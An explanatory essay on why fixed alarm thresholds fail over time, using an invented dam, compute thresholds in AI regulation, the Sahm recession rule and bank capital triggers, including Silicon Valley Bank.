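# Fixed alarms for growing dangers: why threshold triggers fail and how to choose better ones

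## What a threshold trigger is and what it takes for granted

A threshold trigger is a rule, set in advance, to take a stated action when a measurable quantity reaches a stated value. Dam owners, bank supervisors, health authorities and famine-relief agencies use such rules, and more recently so do companies that develop artificial intelligence. People think hard about the danger once, while things are calm, so that the person on duty later only has to compare two numbers.

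The number, though, usually measures something that tracked the danger when someone set the threshold, rather than the danger itself. That relationship can change later. A threshold that was right in its first year may set off the alarm too late in its twentieth. It may also cause false alarms or never set off an alarm at all.

### An invented dam

Some water always seeps through an earth dam. At the foot of one invented dam, the seepage runs over a weir, a small notched barrier where a technician measures the flow once a week. The dam fails when seepage reaches 200 litres a minute. The owner has set the alarm at 100 litres a minute. When a reading reaches that level, the operators start lowering the reservoir, which takes 8 weeks.

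The *danger* is the harm that the owner wants to prevent, or the probability of that harm: here, the collapse of the dam. No gauge shows it. The weekly seepage reading is the *indicator*, a measurable quantity that people watch in place of the danger; much of the literature calls it a proxy. People settle for proxies for a plain reason, which the philosopher Sven Neth gives in *Against Proxy Optimization*: what they really care about can be too complicated to measure. The *line* is the value of the indicator at which action is due, 100 litres a minute. Indicator, line and action together make up the *trigger*. The *lead time* runs from the alarm until the response takes effect, so it is 8 weeks. (Forecasters often use the same phrase for the time between a warning and the event, which is a different quantity.)

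Four things can then happen when there is an alarm, or when there ought to have been one.

| Outcome | Meaning | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Timely alarm | Enough time remains for the response to work | Seepage grows by 5 litres a minute each week, which leaves 20 weeks between the line and failure |
| Late alarm | Too little time remains for the response to work | Seepage grows by 20 litres a minute each week, and the dam fails 5 weeks after the alarm |
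| False alarm | The danger does not warrant the action | Rain runs into the weir and lifts the reading to 110 while the embankment is sound |
| No alarm | The harm arrives and the indicator never reached the line | Most of the water finds a path that misses the weir, and the reading stays at 60 until the dam fails |

A late alarm is harder to recognize as a failure. Everyone followed the rule, and the alarm was logged well before the collapse, so someone who checked only whether the alarm came first would count it as a success.

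The owner of the invented dam knows the figure at which it fails, which a real owner would not. FERC's *Threshold Values and Action Levels* (2020), a set of slides for dam owners from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes weir readings as difficult to tie to design or analysis. Owners therefore base their thresholds on past readings and on the rate of change. FERC defines a threshold value as a reading that departs significantly from the normal range and prompts an action. A threshold set this way marks readings that are unusual for that dam, which may or may not be dangerous.

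It also depends on the *baseline*, the state that people or instruments treat as normal when they judge change. Dam Safety Toolbox's *Seepage Surveillance & Monitoring* recommends recording seepage from season to season and year to year for this comparison, and noting recent rain, which can change the flow. A *level trigger* fires at a stated value, like the 100 litres, while a *change trigger* fires on accumulated or accelerating change. FERC's advice for weirs allows both.

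Real dams can also fail much faster. In internal erosion, seeping water carries soil out of the embankment. According to *Internal Erosion of Earth Dams*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, the process may show little or no outward sign, and a dam may breach within hours of the signs becoming obvious. An 8-week response would be too slow to prevent such a breach.

### Why people draw the line beforehand

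An owner has reasons not to rely solely on the weekly judgment of a good hired engineer, though all this might make that option appealing.

One reason to set the threshold in advance is speed. A technician who knows the line can tell at the weir whether a reading calls for action, so FERC's *Best Practices* (2020) says technicians should have the threshold and action levels with them when they measure. Another reason is that excuses come easily later. When the owner lowers a reservoir, they lose water and perhaps electricity, so when the reading reaches 103, somebody will suggest that rain caused it or that one more reading would settle the matter. They may be right, but the owner chose 100 before anyone knew which week would be inconvenient, and that makes the limit harder to dismiss. Some of this benefit remains even if 97 or 105 would have worked as well. This is the argument for a *bright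 line*, a clear, partly arbitrary limit that people keep because it is easy to recognise and hard to dispute.

A written figure also lets an inspector check compliance by comparing the log with the date the operators opened the outlets. Nobody can check compliance with "lower the reservoir if it looks bad". The figure also lets the repair crew, the power company and the town downstream prepare for the same event, even if they never speak to each other. FERC asks that each action have a set period for completion and procedures for notifying people.

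Dan Davies argues more generally, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, that the manager of a small system can keep all of it in their head, but a larger one needs reports. Some of those reports will contain numbers that trigger an investigation when they stray far enough from the norm. Davies thinks it is just about possible to manage without such numbers, but less tenable as the system grows. This seems right, so the sensible alternative to a bad threshold is usually a better threshold or a better indicator, with judgement added.

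The drawback of a fixed threshold is that whatever the engineer assumed when choosing 100 litres stays in the plan along with the number. Dams stand for decades, and according to FERC's *Monitoring the Performance of Dams* (2014), the document in which an owner defines action levels and thresholds holds information that stays "relatively unchanged" through the life of the project, unless a significant modification or investigation creates a need for new instruments.

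### Four assumptions

Anyone who relies on a fixed line assumes the following:

- The reading keeps its meaning. This fails under *drift*, a change over time in how much danger a given reading stands for, with nobody gaming it: the channel to the weir silts up, and 100 litres a minute now goes with a weaker dam than before.
- Nobody bends the reading. This fails under *gaming*, when people change the indicator without a matching change in the danger in order to stay on one side of the line: an owner who wants to keep the reservoir full pipes some of the seepage around the weir.
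- Enough time remains after the alarm. This fails when the danger grows faster than the engineer expected, or when lowering the reservoir takes longer than the plan allows.
- Someone acts. This fails when the operators take the alarm for another false one, or when the owner responds to a reading of 105 by moving the line to 120.

All four have to hold at once. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding over the life of the dam, and they fail independently, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. In practice, one failure can lead to another. For example, if drift produces a run of false alarms, the operators will be slower to believe the next one. If each still had a 90 percent chance of holding but failures tended to occur together, the chance that all four hold would be above 66 percent, but never above 90 percent.

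Dam engineers already have most of this on their checklists. FERC's *Dam Safety Monitoring 101* (2020) tells owners to ask how quickly a failure would develop, at what point they could detect it, what they would do and whether they would have time to do it. FERC calls a monitoring plan "useless" if nobody evaluates the information, and warns against looking at levels but ignoring trends. Those questions don't cover an owner who distorts the readings. Economists have given that possibility far more attention, under the name Goodhart's law.

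### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s many central banks wanted to control inflation but could not steer it directly, so they adopted targets for the money supply instead. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that had become targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart generalized this into a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

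Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line and says it rests only on limited empirical observation. The evidence was rather mixed. Goodhart concedes that the oil shock of 1973–74, the jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have weakened these relationships anyway. Remarkably, the chosen targets did worst, though selection might explain some of the gap. A central bank that picks the series with the best past record probably picks one that has been a little lucky, and luck does not carry over. The rest of the gap comes from behaviour. Banks and borrowers adjust when the authorities start to target a number, and the authorities, who would like to report success, can be tempted to ignore this.

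The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her sentence is better written but makes a looser claim. Davies objects that something was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets the room temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The same is true of counting smallpox infections to eliminate the disease. Goodhart's problem arises when people monitor one thing in order to control another that they cannot observe, and the relation between the two breaks down. On that reading, seepage is exposed to the problem because it is a proxy for the hidden state of the embankment.

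### When nobody is optimising anything

An alarm line is an unusual target because nobody at an honestly run dam is trying to push the seepage reading up or down, so on the stricter definitions Goodhart's law does not apply to it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four variants and speak of a Goodhart effect only where optimisation causes the relation between goal and proxy to collapse. They define optimisation broadly: a regulator who merely admits the cases on one side of a threshold is already selecting, and that is enough for some of the variants. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, do not require that anyone intend to cheat, but they still require feedback, meaning that someone or something must reward or select on the basis of the proxy. Seepage involves no such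 feedback, because the water is not rewarded for staying under 100 litres a minute.

The relation can still break down, whether or not anyone tries to control the indicator. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example of both. Sales of wedding rings in April go along with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the regularity would collapse, as Goodhart described. But Steele also mentions that the link between marriage and parenthood had already weakened, without any such restriction. If a planner had used ring sales only to forecast the need for maternity beds, those forecasts would have become less accurate too.

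Other writers on metrics also recognize this second route. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists, separately from cheating, the failure that occurs when people keep using a formerly useful measure after underlying changes have made it irrelevant. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, uses "transfer failure" for a relationship that was right when someone learned it but out of date by the time they acted on it. The cause can be a changed environment, with no opponent involved, or something working against the person who relies on the relationship.

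Suppose that all the dam's seepage passed over the weir when the engineer set the alarm threshold. Over the years, silt builds up in the channel until half the water bypasses the weir. The weir reading now reaches the threshold of 100 litres a minute when 200 are coming through the embankment, so the alarm goes off only as the dam fails. This happens even though the technician has read the weir correctly every week and the owner has been honest.

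A fixed alarm therefore deserves the same suspicion as a target, although the remedies differ. Manheim's suggestions for preventing gaming include keeping the metric secret and adding randomness to it, but neither would help with silt. An auditor looking for a motive or a falsified log would also find nothing, because silt involves neither.

In a comment submitted before a FERC workshop, one dam owner asked whether an instrument's action levels should be lowered when its readings have been falling for a long time. The answer depends on why they are falling, and two different causes can produce identical readings. If less water is getting through the embankment, the existing action level may still be sound. If the same amount is getting through but less of it reaches the weir, the action level is too high and becomes more so every year.

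## How the same reading comes to mean a different danger

Silt changes how much seepage a given weir reading represents. The embankment can also change, making the same amount of seepage more dangerous even when it is measured correctly. In both cases, the alarm threshold stays at 100 litres a minute while the danger at that reading changes.

### The danger at the line

Let *p*(*x*, *t*) be the probability of harm when the indicator reads *x* at time *t*. An engineer setting the alarm threshold at time 0 looks for the reading *c* at which this probability reaches the maximum the owner will tolerate. Drift occurs when *p*(*c*, *t*) later moves away from that level while *c* stays fixed. If the probability at *c* rises, the alarm comes late or never. If it falls, the alarm goes off when the danger does not justify the response.

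The change in danger over time is a sum:

d*p*/d*t* = (∂*p*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + ∂*p*/∂*t*

The product to the left of the plus sign is the change in danger that comes with a change in the reading. The term ∂*p*/∂*t* is drift, the change in danger at a fixed reading. A chart of weekly readings shows only changes in *x*, so it can stay flat while the danger grows every year.

Suppose the clay core of the invented dam weakens with age. When new, the dam would fail at a seepage of about 200 litres a minute, and this failure point drops by 4 litres a minute each year. The engineer's estimate of the failure point has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. Once seepage starts to grow, it increases by 5 litres a minute each week, so it rises by another 40 during the 8 weeks that the operators need to lower the reservoir. An alarm at 100 therefore comes in time only if the dam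 can withstand 140.

| Age of dam | Expected failure point (litres a minute) | Chance of failure before the reservoir is down, after an alarm at 100 | Line that would keep this chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 5 years | 180 | 2% | 80 |
| 10 years | 160 | 16% | 60 |
| 15 years | 140 | 50% | 40 |
| 20 years | 120 | 84% | 20 |

The reading at the weir could stay at 50 for all twenty years. By the thirteenth year, 50 would be above the corrected line, but no one could tell that from the log.

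A real owner could not draw up this table, because estimating how often dams fail at a given reading requires counting failures, and each dam fails at most once. People who suspect drift therefore usually have to argue from the mechanism, such as clay aging or channels silting up, long before they have statistics.

### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects describes a regulator who pursues a goal by permitting every state in which a metric reaches a threshold. An alarm works the same way, except that the metric must stay below the threshold, so the owner permits a full reservoir as long as the reading is under 100.

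In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high reading tends to combine a high true value with a large error. Suppose true seepage varies around 80 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10. When the weir reads 100, the best estimate of the true flow is 90. Manheim and Garrabrant say of this effect that "it cannot be avoided", and some alarms will be false however careful the technician is. An engineer can allow for the effect while conditions stay the same. But if typical seepage rises to 90, the best estimate for a reading of 100 becomes 95, even though the noise has not changed.

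The *extremal* variant concerns readings outside the range in which people learned how the reading relates to the danger. Alarm thresholds often lie outside that range, because owners set them at values they hope never to see. Sometimes the model is too simple. A straight line fits the record between 20 and 60 litres a minute, but the danger rises faster above 60, so 100 is much worse than the engineer extrapolated. Sometimes a different process takes over. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. Similarly, if the notch in the weir could carry only 90 litres a minute and the rest spilled round the sides, the alarm at 100 would never go off. In the taxonomy, selection pushes the metric to these extremes, but at a dam a wet winter is enough to do so.

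Responding to an alarm can also change the relationship between the reading and the danger, which is the *causal* variant. If a builder chooses sites for windmills by wind speed, enough windmills will slow the wind. When the dam's operators lower the reservoir by half, the water pressure drops and the reading falls to 60. In the old records, 60 came from a sound embankment under full pressure, but now a damaged embankment under half the pressure can produce the same reading. An owner who takes it to mean the dam is safe will refill the reservoir too soon.

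The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A technician who earns a bonus for every month without an alarm might likewise learn to visit the weir at the driest hour, and banks have far more elaborate ways of managing the figures that supervisors watch. As a result, the alarm stays silent when someone would lose out if it sounded.

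Only this last variant involves gaming. In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim treats the other three as mistakes that can happen without an opponent, and singles out causal errors as the hardest to prevent through caution. Neither the ageing core nor the silt fits neatly under any of the four headings. A reader's comment under the post comes closer to describing them, because its list of causes of "proxy drift" includes a change in the surroundings that affects what people care about but not the proxy.

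Manheim and Garrabrant's paper also covers this, in a minor case that they call an ignored additional cause. The goal may depend on something that the metric does not measure, or the metric may respond to something unrelated to the goal. They do not discuss what happens when the ignored cause grows over the years. If it increases the danger without affecting the reading, a fixed threshold catches too little, as has happened with legal thresholds for AI models. If it raises only the reading, the threshold produces false alarms, which seems to have happened with a well-known recession indicator.

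### Training operations as a line for AI models

The total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, often abbreviated to FLOP (floating-point operations), is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and lawmakers use it as an indicator of danger. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 covers any developer who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest obligations on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

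Here the ignored cause is efficiency. Better methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score *C* and related it to training operations *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *k* is the gain in capability from more computing, and *b* captures the quality of the methods. The estimated *k* averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, *F* has to shrink by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year for capability to stay constant.

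A capability that took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. It would be under the Californian threshold from the start and would fall below the European one after about 15 months.

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, and fiftyfold would bring 10²⁶ operations down to 4 × 10²² in two years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that some estimates could change by almost a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a still higher estimate for the narrower question of how fast developers can match a capability that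 somebody has already reached. That question matters a lot for a legal line, which is supposed to mark a known level of ability. Nearly all of these figures imply that a line set at a fixed number of operations will stop marking the same level of ability within a few years.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Direct evidence came just over a year later, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

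"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the discussion under backslashN's Shortform (2026), a forum thread about the figures, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. California treats a company as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold, so Anthropic may still be covered. But a rival that matched Anthropic's smaller frontier models and never trained a bigger one would not be covered.

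### More models over the line, and more danger below it

Critics of fixed compute lines also have the opposite complaint, that the lines will catch far too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They projected the world's total AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They then assigned a share of it to training and spread that share over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Running the projection 1,000 times gave these medians:

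| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, total by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, total by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The top two rows are cumulative, which exaggerates the contrast with the bottom one, but the yearly additions also grow. The median count of models above 10²⁵ rises by 22 in 2025 and by 48 in 2028. The 90 percent intervals are wide, ranging from 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and from 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within the intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years.

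Their forecasts also rely on outside estimates of how much computing each model took, which can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after Kaplan's statement thought that several had probably used less than 10²⁶. If other estimates are also too high, fewer models are over the threshold than the table indicates.

Both complaints can be true. Developers spend more on computing each year, so more models exceed any fixed number of operations. They also get more out of each operation, so a model needs fewer operations to be dangerous. A regulator can end up supervising a long list of models that omits some of the most capable ones.

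It is less clear which way the line should move. Kumar and Manning examine lines that follow the largest training run, such as one that covers every model within a factor of 10 of it. The number of new models covered each year then stays at a median of 14 to 16, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 6 to 35, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the line rises as the largest run grows. When that run goes from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations, the line goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and a new model at 5 × 10²⁶ is exempt, although last year's line would have covered it and better methods have probably made it more capable. Kumar and Manning say that the choice of line depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of computing or from closeness to the frontier, and they leave that question open. If the danger lies in what a model can do, whatever its competitors can do, the line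 should fall about sixfold a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. If the danger comes mostly from being ahead, for example because nobody has yet seen what such models do, a rising line makes sense.

Carnegie expected risky models to fall outside California's law, while the law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected the law to cover more developers. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, but Orrick notes that there is no guarantee they will keep pace.

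### Why regulators count operations anyway

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, which is a large advantage over any test of what a model can do. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then the developer has spent the money to train it and may already be using it internally. Counting operations is also easy, and two engineers who count the same run should get about the same answer, whereas they could disagree at length about whether a model is dangerous.

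Kumar and Manning, following earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defend the count as an initial filter because it correlates with capability and potential risk and picks out the models that deserve a closer look. This seems a reasonable use of a crude number. A filter that lets too many models through to the second stage wastes some of the inspectors' time, though they can partly make up for this by dismissing harmless models quickly. But efficiency gains cause the opposite error, letting models that deserve a closer look fall below the line. The second stage cannot correct this error because nobody inspects those models.

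A developer can easily check how much compute it used in training, but Nesov's revised guess suggests that an outsider without access to the developer's records could be wrong by a factor of three or more. That is a large error when the European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

Some dangers never depended on the number of training operations. Carnegie mentions that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall below California's threshold, although a US government centre found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safeguards, than similar American models. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but only by accident, because the number of training operations has little to do with how well a developer has secured the model.

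### The Sahm rule and the recession alarm of 2024

The Sahm rule is a recession alarm based on US unemployment. The economist Claudia Sahm created it in 2019 to fill a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* describes: the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose dating of recessions economists treat as official, announces them after they are under way and sometimes after they have ended. The formula needs only the monthly unemployment rate:

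Sahm reading = (average rate over the latest three months) − (lowest three-month average of the past twelve months)

The rule signals that a recession has begun when the rise in unemployment reaches 0.5 percentage points. Because it is a change trigger with a moving baseline, it can adapt to slow shifts in the normal level of unemployment, unlike a fixed threshold of, say, 6 percent.

Applied to the data since 1949, the Sahm rule picks out nearly every US recession, and its one acknowledged slip was an alarm in 1959 that came five months before a recession did. Most of that record is hindsight, because Sahm published the rule in 2019 and could see all the earlier recessions when choosing the formula. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* observes that people generally construct such rules to give no false alarms on past data. The rule's good record is therefore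 partly a product of how it was selected, as with the money-supply measures that central banks picked.

The next alarm came on 2 August 2024, when a weak jobs report for July took the reading past 0.5. Daniel reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024) that Sahm was not concerned that the country was then in recession and thought that "this time really could be different".

Sahm gave a reason to doubt the rule before the inconvenient result came in, which makes disowning that result less suspicious. On 29 July, with the reading at 0.43, Fortune (2024) quoted Sahm's warning that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market because the pandemic and immigration had caused unusual shifts in labour supply. In an op-ed the following week, which Fortune (2024) covered on 7 August, Sahm explained that unemployment can rise because there are fewer jobs or because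 more people are looking for work, and that the formula does not distinguish between the two. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, agreed that the rule was "designed for a decline in labor demand, not a rise in immigration".

Invented round numbers, in millions of people, show how this works:

| | Start | One million jobs disappear | Two million job seekers arrive and half find work |
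|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 160 | 160 | 162 |
| Employed | 153.6 | 152.6 | 154.6 |
| Unemployed | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

After three months at 4.6 percent, the Sahm reading is 0.6 in both cases and the alarm goes off. But the economy is shrinking in only one of them. In the other it employs a million more people than before, and the unemployment rate should fall again as jobs catch up with the new arrivals. In most of the downturns from which Sahm derived the rule, a half-point rise presumably meant that employers were cutting jobs. When labour supply began to grow unusually fast, the same rise signalled less danger. The moving baseline did not correct for this, because it adjusts for the level of unemployment but not its cause.

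Employ America argued instead that the Federal Reserve should cut interest rates even if the rule was wrong this time. Unemployment had still risen in a way historically associated with recession, and there is some risk even below the threshold. A related indicator with a threshold of 0.3 points usually crosses it only after a recession has begun, so it misses the opening months. On this view, such rules can help someone respond to a recession but are of little use in preventing one.

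By 13 November 2026 the Sahm reading was 0.00 and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). This fits Sahm's explanation but does not confirm it, since the reading compares the present only with the past twelve months and would also have returned to zero some time after a real recession. The number of people in work is a better check because it falls in one column of the table and rises in the other, and payroll employment is one of the two series the NBER watches most closely when it dates a recession.

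## What happens when people respond to the indicator

Hardly anyone takes or leaves a job to keep the Sahm reading under 0.5, but bankers and shareholders pay close attention to the ratio at which supervisors would close their bank. Once people know about a trigger and stand to gain or lose by it, their response can make the reading less reliable in several ways, and these need different remedies.

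The dam owner who pipes seepage around the weir is gaming the indicator. Another owner seals the leaks but neglects the spillway gates to do it. This is *displaced effort*. The weir reading is accurate, but the danger has moved to the gates, which the weir does not measure.

The reading can also change because people expect the response. Suppose the power company knows that the operators will lower the reservoir at 100 litres a minute. When the reading reaches 95, the company runs its turbines hard to use the water while it can. The pressure drops and the reading goes back to 80, so the operators do nothing. In spring the reservoir refills behind a damaged embankment, even though nobody lied or neglected anything.

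### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other lenders. In the 1980s US supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many of the owners had nothing left to lose and took bigger risks, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Supervisors call this kind of leniency *forbearance*. Congress tried to end it in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a set of capital ratios at which supervisors must step in. These were the main lines during both the 2008–2010 bank failures and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023:

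| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
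| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Supervisors must go further, for example by forcing the bank to sell shares or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | No separate line | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Supervisors must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

A bank's worst ratio determines its category. Risk-weighting means counting safer assets at less than their full value. An ordinary business loan counts in full, many government-backed mortgage bonds count at 20 percent, and US Treasury bonds count at zero.

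The ratios use book values, which lag behind what the assets are actually worth. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and owes depositors $92 million, so its capital is $8 million. Its borrowers get into trouble, and a buyer would now pay only $93 million for the loans. The bank's real capital is now $1 million, about 1 percent of its assets, but its capital on the books is still 8 percent. By the first measure, supervisors should be closing it. Under the accounting rules in force in 2008, a bank recorded a loan loss only when the loss had become probable, and its managers had a lot of discretion in judging when that was.

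Managers can also put off the loss by lending a struggling borrower the money to pay the interest on its old loan. *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2005) found signs of this in Japan. Firms in poor financial condition were more likely to get additional credit, particularly from banks whose reported capital was close to the required minimum. A bank that games the indicator this way postpones recording the loss but makes it larger.

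In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the American rule had worked. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through it. The GAO blamed the rule's reliance on capital, which can lag behind other signs of trouble such as weak earnings and bad loans. It recommended that regulators consider adding another kind of trigger.

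The comparison is damaging, but it covers only banks that failed. It leaves out any bank that raised capital because its managers feared the 8 percent line and then survived the crisis. Supervisors told the GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The failures it prevented are much harder to count.

### Silicon Valley Bank

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported total capital of about 16 percent of risk-weighted assets and core capital of about 8 percent of all assets. Both figures were far above the minimums for a well-capitalized bank. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

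The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. It classed most of them as bonds it would hold to maturity, so accounting rules let it carry them at roughly what it had paid. The unrealized loss on these bonds was about $15 billion. Deducting that loss would have wiped out almost all of the parent company's equity of about $16 billion, but the ratios did not reflect it.

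Much of this looks like displaced effort. The risk weights mainly measure the chance that borrowers will not repay, so a bank can improve its ratio by swapping business loans for long-term government-backed bonds, even though it would then lose more if interest rates rose. It is hard to say how much the ratio influenced Silicon Valley Bank's choice. Deposits had come in faster than the bank could find borrowers, so it might have bought the bonds anyway.

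A plainer case of gaming involved the bank's internal limits on interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had switched to modelling assumptions that reduced the measured risk, instead of fully dealing with the risk. For example, it assumed that deposits would stay longer, which brought it closer to meeting its limit without changing its bonds or deposits.

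This doesn't strengthen the case for discretion. Supervisors had discretion in the savings and loan crisis and mostly used it to wait. In *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated the cost of waiting in a later crisis, using 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014. If supervisors had closed banks according to a ratio that deducts part of the value of non-performing loans from capital, the median bank would have closed more than a year earlier. Cole and White estimated that the delay cost as much as $18.5 billion, over a third of the total cost of the failures. They had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which banks had failed. Still, their proposal to keep intervention mandatory but change the indicator that triggers it seems the right response to the GAO's finding.

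### When the price already includes the rescue

Share prices look like a good replacement. Traders do not wait for an accountant to declare a loss probable, and many of them have money at stake in judging a bank correctly. Silicon Valley Bank's shares lost about two thirds of their value during 2022, while its capital ratios stayed well above the regulatory minimums. Technology-related shares fell generally that year, so the decline was not a clean signal of the bank's own condition.

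Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott found a difficulty with this idea in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Traders price a bank at what they expect it to be worth, including the effect of any help. If a supervisor uses the price to decide whether to help, the price and the decision depend on each other.

Suppose that traders know a bank's underlying value, meaning its value without help. The supervisor does not know it, but wants to intervene whenever it is below 50. Intervention adds 10. If traders expect the supervisor to get this right, the prices are:

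| Underlying value | Intervention | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | 45 |
| 45 | Yes | 55 |
| 55 | No | 55 |
| 65 | No | 65 |

Banks worth 45 and 55 both trade at 55, so the supervisor cannot tell from the price which of them needs help. The same is true of every price from 50 up to 60. The supervisor can recognize very weak banks and clearly sound ones, but the price is ambiguous for banks near the threshold, where the supervisor most needs the information.

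A mechanical rule does no better. Suppose the supervisor announces that it will intervene whenever the price drops below 50, and consider the bank worth 45 without a rescue. If traders expect a rescue, they pay 55, and at that price the supervisor doesn't intervene. If they expect no rescue, they pay 45, which triggers one. In both cases, the price leads to the opposite of what traders expected.

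The traders in the example already know everything about the bank, so better traders would not solve this. In the model, the supervisor needs some information of their own. Suppose bank examiners can estimate the underlying value to within 4. They will estimate between 41 and 49 for the bank worth 45, and between 51 and 59 for the bank worth 55. When the supervisor sees a price of 55, the examiners' estimate shows which bank it is. If the examiners can be wrong by 8, the ranges become 37 to 53 and 47 to 63, and an estimate of 50 could be for either bank. Any two underlying values that share a price are 10 apart, so in this example the examiners' error has to stay below 5. In general, it has to be less than half of what the intervention adds. Market prices can therefore supplement a good examiner's work but cannot replace it. With a more powerful rescue, the examiners' estimates can be less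 accurate, because the banks that share a price are further apart in underlying value.

Bond and colleagues also consider a second security that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. In the example, it would trade close to its full payout for the bank worth 45 and close to zero for the bank worth 55. The supervisor could then identify the bank by looking at this price together with the share price. However, someone would have to create this market and keep enough people trading in it.

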